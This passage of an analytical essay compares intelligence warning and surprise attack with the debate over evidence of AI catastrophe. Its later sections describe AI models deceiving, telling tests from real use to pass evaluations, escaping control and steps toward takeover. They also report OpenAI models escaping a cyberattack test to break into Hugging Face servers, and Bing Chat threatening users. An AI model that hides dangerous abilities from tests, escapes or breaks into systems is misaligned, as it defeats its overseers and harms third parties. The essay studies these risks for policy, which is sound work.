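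Dahl concludes that precise information about a plot prevents attacks if officials will listen. He rejects the usual view that agencies already hold the information and need more imagination or better organisation to connect it. His 2008 Belfer Center policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, compares two plots in New York. In February 1993 American agencies failed to prevent the bombing of the World Trade Center. A few months later they stopped a plan to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels, because the FBI had an informant among the plotters. The first attack had led investigators to look for similar groups and made their superiors more willing to listen.

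Dahl's 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, extends the comparison to Pearl Harbor and Midway, but reviewers disagree about what he found. According to *Constructing Cassandra*, a review in the CIA's journal, he blames Pearl Harbor on a lack of specific intelligence. Sculerati, a retired Air Force colonel, thinks he argues that the information was available both times but only the commanders at Midway were receptive. Sculerati adds that Dahl does not examine the difference between military commanders, who are used to acting on incomplete information, and police, who need evidence that will stand up in court.

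The condition that leaders must be receptive also makes the thesis hard to refute. If historians judge receptiveness by whether leaders acted, every ignored warning confirms the thesis. To test it, they would need independent evidence of receptiveness, such as how often a leader had accepted earlier warnings. Dahl partly explains receptiveness by the evidence leaders are given. In START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement*, he told an audience that decision-makers will not accept even a great analysis without "some darn solid evidence".

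Betts and Dahl mostly studied different threats. Betts wrote about wars between states, where responding to a warning can mean mobilising a country, which is costly and provocative. Dahl studied plots that police can stop by arresting a few suspects. His findings are encouraging even for new methods of attack, because an informant can reveal a plan that no analyst imagined. They are less useful for accidents and natural processes, which involve no plot for an informant to reveal.

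### Situational and fundamental surprise

Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of the 1973 war, distinguished two kinds of surprise. In a situational surprise, people are wrong about a particular matter, such as the date or place of an attack, but their general understanding remains sound. In a fundamental surprise, they discover that their general understanding was wrong. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* illustrates the difference with a lottery. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has a situational surprise, while someone who wins without buying one has a fundamental surprise.

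Shapira reports in *Early Warning Revisited* that Lanir thought Israel had experienced a fundamental surprise in 1973, although war with Egypt was a familiar danger. Whether a surprise is fundamental therefore depends on what the victims believed as well as on how new the event was. COVID-19 was closer to a situational surprise for most governments, because they already believed that a pandemic would come.

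People who have suffered a fundamental surprise may treat it as a situational one. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a case study of a computer failure, calls this the fundamental surprise error and describes how an organisation reinterpreted a deep problem as a local, technical one. The IDF may have made the same error in Gaza when it focused on whichever weapon had last surprised it, without questioning its theory of what Hamas wanted.

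Lanir's distinction is more useful for learning from a surprise than for preventing one, because people usually find out only afterwards which beliefs were wrong. Eisenberg (2019) argues that data analysis may help systems adapt to situational surprises but not to fundamental ones.

### Hindsight and the study of failures

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome changes people's view of the evidence (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a description of about 150 words of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four outcomes. One group read only the description, while four other groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, with a different outcome for each group.

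Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had read that the British won. A false report had a similar effect, raising the probability given to a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Across this and three other stories, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled its odds.

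The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. In one version, those who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 out of 7, against 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. An inquiry into a surprise attack does something similar when it picks out signals from old reports, knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students also overestimated what they would have known if they hadn't been told the outcome.

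Later tests have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Even the original effect was too small to make a negligible danger look obvious. If hindsight doubles the odds, an event that seemed to have a 2 percent chance will afterwards seem to have had about 4 percent. A real disaster may affect people more than reading a paragraph about Nepal, but hindsight bias alone is not enough reason to dismiss the inquiries, especially where officials had written down their warnings beforehand.

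The way researchers choose their cases may distort the lessons more. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials ignored a warning before 18 of 20 surprise attacks. Researchers who studied only those attacks would find ignored warnings in 90 percent of them. But if officials also ignored 1,782 similar warnings after which nothing happened, then only 18 of 1,800 ignored warnings, or 1 percent, came before an attack. Officials need to know the second percentage, which researchers cannot calculate from the attacks alone.

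Studying only foiled plots causes the same problem, as Dahl acknowledges about his 176. Informants may have been just as common in the plots that succeeded. The foiled plots may also have been easier to stop, and Dahl observed in 2008 that none of the recent ones had involved al-Qaeda's "first team". Comparing the two New York plots is more informative, though it covers only one pair.

Ikani also criticises the emphasis on isolated failures and proposes grading each warning on the analysis, its communication to those who needed it, and their response. The American warning about Ukraine would score well on analysis and communication but less well on response. Grading warnings this way shows which part failed, but not how often warnings of that quality are wrong.

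### Dangers missing from the list

Analysts who use Bayes' rule compare only the hypotheses they have thought of. Leaving a hypothesis out in effect gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Suppose an analyst thinks a troop movement has a 70 percent chance of being an exercise and a 30 percent chance of being a bluff, and never considers an invasion. Then the analyst gets a report of activity that is equally rare in exercises and bluffs but 100 times as common before invasions. The analyst's estimates stay at 70 and 30 percent. If the analyst had started with a 1 percent chance of invasion, the report would have raised it to about 50 percent.

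As a precaution, analysts can reserve some probability for "something else", but they cannot update it properly because nobody can say how likely a given report would be if "something else" were true. They can still notice when a report is very unlikely under every hypothesis on the list. That is a reason to look for a new hypothesis, even though the odds between the existing ones may not change. The low ozone readings over Antarctica were evidence of this kind.

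Once a danger is on the list, analysts need to estimate likelihoods. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) find that even wars and coups, though there have been many, are too rare and too inconsistently recorded for reliable predictive models. For an event that has never happened, analysts have to rely on theory to estimate the chance of seeing a sign beforehand.

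Analysts can still count how often the sign appears in ordinary times, which limits how strongly it can count as evidence of the event. If a sign appears in 5 percent of ordinary months, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20, because the chance of seeing it before the event cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose some experts think the sign would precede the event 20 percent of the time and others think 90 percent. The ratio is then 4 or 18, and seeing the sign raises a starting probability of 1 percent to about 4 or 15 percent.

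Disagreement about the starting probability can matter more. With a likelihood ratio of 16, a person who starts at 0.1 percent reaches 1.6 percent, while a person who starts at 10 percent reaches 64 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Past cases would normally help to settle the starting figure, but an unprecedented threat has none. Fischhoff's example is the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can disprove a claim that it was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. Because the war did not happen, the only estimate we can rule out is 100 percent.

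### What zero events can show

A record without any events is still evidence about how often they happen. Suppose that 30 periods have passed without a disaster, that the chance of one was the same in each, and that the periods were independent. If the chance per period is *p*, the probability of 30 quiet periods in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent, so 30 quiet periods rule out only rates above that level at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 percent per period takes about 300 quiet periods.

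The 9.5 percent figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the true rate could be zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to get a single estimate. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After 30 periods with no events, the rule gives a 1/32 chance, or about 3 percent, of an event in the next period. A different starting assumption would give a different estimate.

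The calculation also assumes that the periods are comparable, which is doubtful when the threat is new. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war between them. If the risk had been the same every year, its upper limit would be about 3.8 percent a year. But the risk in 1950, when the Soviet Union had a handful of bombs, was probably different from the risk during the Cuban missile crisis or today.

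When a new technology creates the danger, the periods before it existed do not count. Centuries without an atomic explosion were no evidence about the risk after physicists discovered fission. If the technology existed in only three of the 30 quiet periods, the upper limit on the risk rises from 9.5 percent to 63 percent. "It has never happened" is very weak reassurance in that case, although such a wide range is not evidence that the danger is large. If a disaster would leave no survivors, people will always find that it has never happened, however high the risk has been.

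Analysts can sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by dividing it into stages that have their own records. Before the September 11 attacks, hijackings and suicide bombings both had long histories, and only the use of hijackers trained as pilots lacked a precedent. The chance of the whole event is the chance of the first stage multiplied by the chance of each later stage, given those before it. Analysts who treat the stages as independent can badly underestimate this chance, because a group determined enough to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next.

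### When a small chance is enough

Officials sometimes have to decide before anyone can narrow the probability. Decision analysts use the cost-loss rule, a general form of the test in the Pearl Harbor model. It is worth acting when

probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avoid

Only the avoidable part of the loss from an attack counts in setting the threshold for action. In the earlier example of a mobilisation, a surprise attack causes a loss of 100 units, an attack on a mobilised army a loss of 60, and the mobilisation itself a loss of 1. Mobilising therefore avoids a loss of 40 if an attack comes, so the threshold is a 1/40, or 2.5 percent, chance of attack. Any risk of provoking a war would have to be added to the loss from mobilising. An official who acts whenever the chance is exactly 2.5 percent will be wrong 39 times out of 40 on average, so a long list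 of false alarms does not prove that a policy is bad.

A false alarm can end an official's career. Posner saw that analysts are blamed individually for a false alarm but share the blame for a missed attack, and The Cipher Brief describes the same imbalance for officials. An official's threshold for acting on a warning is therefore higher than the public's.

The main objection to the rule is that countless imagined threats would pass it. If a catastrophe would cost a million times as much as the protection against it, the threat passes whenever its chance is more than one in a million. People can invent such threats faster than anyone can investigate them. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing an avoidable loss of a million units, and protection against each costs 1 unit. Protecting against any one of them avoids an expected loss of 10 units, so they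 all pass. Protecting against all of them would cost 1,000 units, and the government may have only 100.

Because its money is limited, the government should rank the threats by the expected loss that each unit of spending would avoid. But the ranking depends on probabilities, which are close to guesses for unprecedented threats. If the real chance is one in ten million, the expected benefit of each protection falls from 10 units to 0.1, and none is worth buying.

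This is a good objection to acting on a threat merely because it would be enormous. It is weaker when the threat has a stated mechanism whose steps other people can test. Laboratory experiments could have disproved Molina and Rowland's theory at several points. Few invented catastrophes can be tested this way, so requiring a testable mechanism shortens the list of threats to consider. But this requirement could also exclude a real danger that arises from a process nobody yet understands well enough to test.

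Some measures also help against many threats at once, and their benefits add up. In the same example, suppose a reserve of hospital equipment costs 5 units and would avoid a tenth of the loss in 100 of the 1,000 scenarios. It avoids an expected loss of 1 unit in each, or 100 in all, and officials do not have to decide which scenario is most likely. In *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, Bar (2025) makes the related argument that intelligence services should prepare to recover from surprises, since they cannot avoid every one. Neither approach helps much against a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, because protection against it has to be in place beforehand.

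## The demand for evidence of AI catastrophe

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophes that advanced AI might cause. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements as examples of a wider demand for evidence of a risk before governments pass costly rules against it.

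Whether it is reasonable to demand evidence of AI catastrophe depends on what would count as evidence and whether it could arrive in time to be useful.

### Five kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence would be an AI catastrophe. A government that insists on this evidence would have to suffer at least one catastrophe first, and it would be too late to act if nobody survived or if people permanently lost control of AI systems. Few people openly ask for such proof, but someone who dismisses the danger because nothing like it has ever happened is in effect asking for it.

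A warning shot, meaning a smaller event of the same kind, would be almost as convincing as a catastrophe and far less harmful. Governments should look for such events, but they can't count on one coming first. For example, an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist its developers might cause no smaller incident first. People can also disagree about whether a small event is the same kind of event as the feared one, as they did about the bombing of the *Cole* and now do about the AI incidents of 2026.

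Developers can measure a model's capabilities before they release it, so it is reasonable to ask them for the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A dangerous capability shows that a catastrophe is possible, but it is weaker evidence that one will happen, just as an army that is able to invade a neighbour may never do so.

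Laboratory demonstrations of harmful behaviour address that gap. Researchers test whether a model lies, cheats or resists instructions, and they have already seen some deception in leading models. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical about AI catastrophe, acknowledge this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers can meet a demand for this kind of evidence in time, though they disagree about how well behaviour in an artificial test predicts behaviour in use.

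A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, that a test catches dangerous models 90 percent of the time, and that harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well 80 percent of the time, the test catches it only 18 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 8 percent.

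Before anyone has built a dangerous system, theoretical argument may be the only evidence available. The argument from power-seeking holds that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from more power and resources, and so might seek them at people's expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of this argument, which it describes as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The other is that AI systems might improve themselves very rapidly. The paper asks for an argument as strong as the political concern it supports. That is a fair request because people can examine an argument before any catastrophe occurs. However, finding a flaw in the argument would only remove a reason to expect a catastrophe, not show that AI is safe.

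### Unreliable probabilities

Advocates of early action often cite probabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people, cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who puts it at 10 to 25 percent. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

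Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that these probabilities should have no role in policy, because none of the three ways a forecaster can justify a probability works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and people looking for similar events end up with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Those comparisons don't help estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

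Another way to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, although nobody has recorded one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

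That leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and people with strong records in general forecasting spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks, but few participants changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the general forecasters' was 0.38 percent. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was 12 percent, at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters.

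Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But ordinary scoring penalizes this so little that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse.

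Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates of existential risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the restriction.

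This is a good argument against treating 3 percent as a measurement, but it does not rule out every decision that uses a probability. If a policy is worth adopting only when the risk exceeds 2 percent, the AI experts' median justifies it and the general forecasters' median does not, so the choice depends on a number that nobody can defend. If a policy is worth adopting at any risk above 0.1 percent, both medians justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even the lower median could be a vast overestimate. But their advice to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates also favours less burdensome policies.

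They make a more confident claim about restrictions on AI development, writing that these are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader objects in a comment under the essay that uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent, but they surely overlap, so the combined chance is lower on the panel's estimates. The survey also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far from extinction. People will be able to check the forecasts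 in 2030, but a correct forecast of large financial losses would not show that the same experts could predict extinction.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity and other general technologies, and think people will remain in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" to mean that the true risk could be zero and that research could determine whether it is.

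In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and further measurements resolved whether it would hit. Nuclear war is different because its probability mainly reflects decisions that people haven't made yet, and more observation will not remove that uncertainty.

The distinction is useful, but it is a reason to do the research quickly, not to treat the risk as zero in the meantime. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, and their measurements could not cause an impact. AI researchers may have less time, and some of the systems they need to study do not exist yet.

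The essay gives two reasons for doubting that misalignment would be catastrophic. Organisations give AI systems important tasks only after the systems have done well on smaller ones. They would not let a robot run a factory if it had broken traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly. A deceptive system might deliberately behave well in these trials, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on safeguards outside the model, such as financial controls.

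Their first reason works well for clumsy systems but poorly for systems that recognise when they are being tested. The second depends on whether detection methods improve as fast as models do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes that control is enough without alignment and rejects setting speculative risks aside. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be broadly right about the labour market in 2035, but contends that events have already falsified, or soon will falsify, some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

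Premature rules also have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. Such limits concentrate power in a few companies, and fewer outsiders can study the models for safety problems. A flaw in one widely used model then affects every product built on it. Early rules can also misclassify tasks. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" covers a program that only reads scanned forms as well as one that decides claims.

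The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it responds to harm that has not happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. As a historical warning, they cite the US government's restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

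Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restrictions. Hospitals and power grids would get help to find weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they were designed mainly against human misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor claim they would also contain a misaligned system more capable than its defenders, but that claim is harder to test.

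### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report summarises the research for governments and does not recommend particular policies.

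The dilemma is worse when convincing evidence appears shortly before a disaster. Suppose it takes two years to write a rule and put it into force. If the evidence appears three years before the disaster, a government loses little by waiting for it. If it appears six months before, a government that waits will have no rule in place. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, and conclude that restrictions would gain little time. But their estimate also means that a danger first seen in the most advanced models could be widespread within months, before most legislatures could pass a law. That strengthens their case for resilience and weakens the case for waiting to fund it until the danger appears.

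Casper and colleagues instead object that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can readily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias remains and is harder to detect.

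Unprecedented harms do not appear in the historical record. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this success led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If the risk had been the same on each flight, they would have ruled out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 28 percent per flight.

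The paper also likens calls for more evidence about AI to tobacco and fossil fuel producers' calls for more research, which were a way to delay regulation. It quotes, without labels, a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 opponent of action on climate change, and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and readers may struggle to tell them apart. The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the later speakers are wrong. People also ask for more evidence when there isn't enough, as some should have done about Iraq's weapons.

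### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way out of the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce process rules now, because those rules produce the missing information.

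They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. Employees who revealed violations would have legal protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

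They answer the objection that this would burden developers by saying that the largest ones have already promised to do much of it. They also respond to the concern that it could lead to stricter rules later, saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. These replies are mostly convincing, though a registration system can outlive its purpose, and small developers may find the paperwork harder than large ones do.

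In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and co-authors including Narayanan wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues, who quote the article, found its proposals too vague and pointed out that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. By July 2025 Bommasani's group was more specific. It wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure of safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers. Companies' terms of service often forbid such researchers from breaking a model's safeguards, even to test them.

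The group also noted that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts. If AI policy followed economics, a theoretical argument about catastrophe would count as evidence, though governments would still have to judge how good it was. Bommasani and his co-authors also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which response, which people can do even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear.

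The two sides therefore broadly agree about producing evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and they call some of these "evidence-seeking policies". Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper all helped write the international report of 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government, even on measures that both sides support.

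The remaining disagreement is about who should have to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever would limit a company's freedom to build. Their opponents can answer that a company whose product might endanger everyone is also imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. More evidence will not settle whether the company's freedom or the public's consent should come first, because the question is partly moral.

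### Security analysts at RAND

RAND, where Wohlstetter studied Pearl Harbor, conducted a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who led it, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team was sceptical of probability estimates and did not produce one. Instead, it tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

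The researchers worked through three means of extinction.

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and resulting winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of germs might kill nearly everyone, but the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
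- **Climate.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could, if an AI system arranged to produce them without inspectors noticing.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer considers extinction immensely difficult to bring about but not absurd, and he thinks someone could create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

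This resembles how Grabo's analysts built an indicator list. It turns a vague fear into separate questions, some of which researchers can test now, such as whether models can persuade people or hide what they are doing. However, the study's definition was so narrow that a disaster that killed half of humanity would not have met it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system that had already taken control could get some people to kill others, or take as long as it liked to hunt down isolated survivors. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone offers little protection after a loss of control. The remaining question is whether AI systems could take control, which Vermeer's three scenarios do not settle.

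Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, writing that this would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI. That overstates the point, since a pause could also make sense to people who valued the benefits highly, if it only delayed those benefits and the risk was large enough. He recommends measures that help in any case, including reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance, and researching AI safety.

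His colleagues Jim Mitre and Joel Predd consider a wider range of dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Mitre (2025) described five to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disabled an enemy's defences. It might shift the balance of power more gradually as armies adopt it. It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons, or it might act independently and escape human control. The race to build it might also cause a war.

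Mitre did not claim that any of these was likely. He asked the government to follow the technology closely, experiment with its uses, and plan for contingencies, including a loss of control. Such plans can be justified with much less evidence than restrictions, because they cost little and nobody has to follow them until a contingency occurs.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) apply the same reasoning to foreign policy. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the most difficult forms the events could take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for difficult AI scenarios whether or not they expect rapid progress.

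Despite its title, their article does not endorse the one percent doctrine. It recommends planning, which takes a government only some staff time. Betts's objections to worst-case analysis also apply more to acting on the worst case than to planning for it. But plans have limited effect if nobody funds what they require, as many governments found with COVID-19.

### Where the comparison with surprise attack fails

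Chorev and Predd treat AI as another source of strategic surprise. The comparison is useful for thinking about how officials respond to ambiguous warnings, but AI differs from a hostile army in ways that change what evidence people can expect.

Surprise attacks are planned by people. Sadat and Sinwar each had a goal, a date and subordinates who knew parts of the plan, so an informant or an intercepted message could have revealed it. An AI catastrophe might instead result from reasonable decisions at many companies, without anyone intending it. In that case there would be no secret plan to steal and no enemy leader to deter. An AI system that pursued a harmful goal could itself become an adversary and hide evidence, but analysts could not judge its intentions from past wars or military doctrine.

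More hopefully, AI developers can experiment on the suspected source of danger. Israeli analysts could not test copies of the Egyptian army to see which situations led it to attack, but AI researchers can run similar tests on a model thousands of times and can also study its internal workings. The ozone problem was similar in that chemists tested the steps of a theory in a laboratory. It is therefore more reasonable to demand laboratory evidence for AI than for most wars. A developer that refuses to run such experiments, or to publish the results, has little right to complain that the evidence is limited.

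Even when a model does not recognise the test, the results of these experiments apply only to existing models, and a later model may behave differently. Developers also test only the situations they have thought of, which was the problem with indicator lists before September 11.

No AI system has ever taken permanent control from people, so researchers have no past cases to study. They can find records for some of the steps in a takeover, such as how often deception succeeds or how quickly attackers exploit a software flaw, but not for the whole sequence. Highly capable AI has existed for only a few years, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that one won't happen.

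Finally, AI companies both create the danger and watch for it, whereas in most of the historical cases different people did each. Their staff are often the first to see a worrying test result, but the companies have reasons to keep it quiet. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting known dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court. An employee who reports a danger that the company has not disclosed is the nearest equivalent to the informants in Dahl's study of foiled plots, so protecting whistleblowers is one of the easier ways to get evidence early.

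## AI indicators and the incidents of 2026

The largest AI developers already keep something like an indicator list. They publish capability thresholds, which are preset levels of AI ability at which specific safeguards should apply, and test whether new models have reached them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. Two months earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test of the same ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computers, but it had no clear rules about which signs of an escape should stop a test.

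### Thresholds as indicators

The 9/11 Commission's four steps fit this practice closely. A developer imagines how a model could contribute to a disaster, names an ability that the disaster would require, tests for that ability, and prepares safeguards for models that have it. The threshold is the indicator, and a test result that meets it is an indication.

A model cannot cause a disaster that requires an ability it lacks. If a model fails a test for that ability, the result is strong reassurance, provided that the test would have found the ability, while a pass shows only that the disaster is possible. The developer writes the list of indicators, runs the tests, interprets the results and chooses the response, and it loses money if the response is to stop.

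### Astra and the Critical level

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical.

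On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and the judgement of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it used tools. OpenAI acted on ambiguous warning, as Copple wants military planners to do, and its response cost much less than mobilizing an army.

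By September 1 the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways to break into both.

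The definition still left room for judgement. It required success against "many" systems, but the examples in the announcement covered one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met. Outsiders have to trust the company's overall verdict, and in this case they have some reason to, since the verdict meant OpenAI had to take burdensome precautions.

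OpenAI released Astra on September 3 even though the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and released the model after judging them sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further filters to catch the rest. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that false alarms from the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

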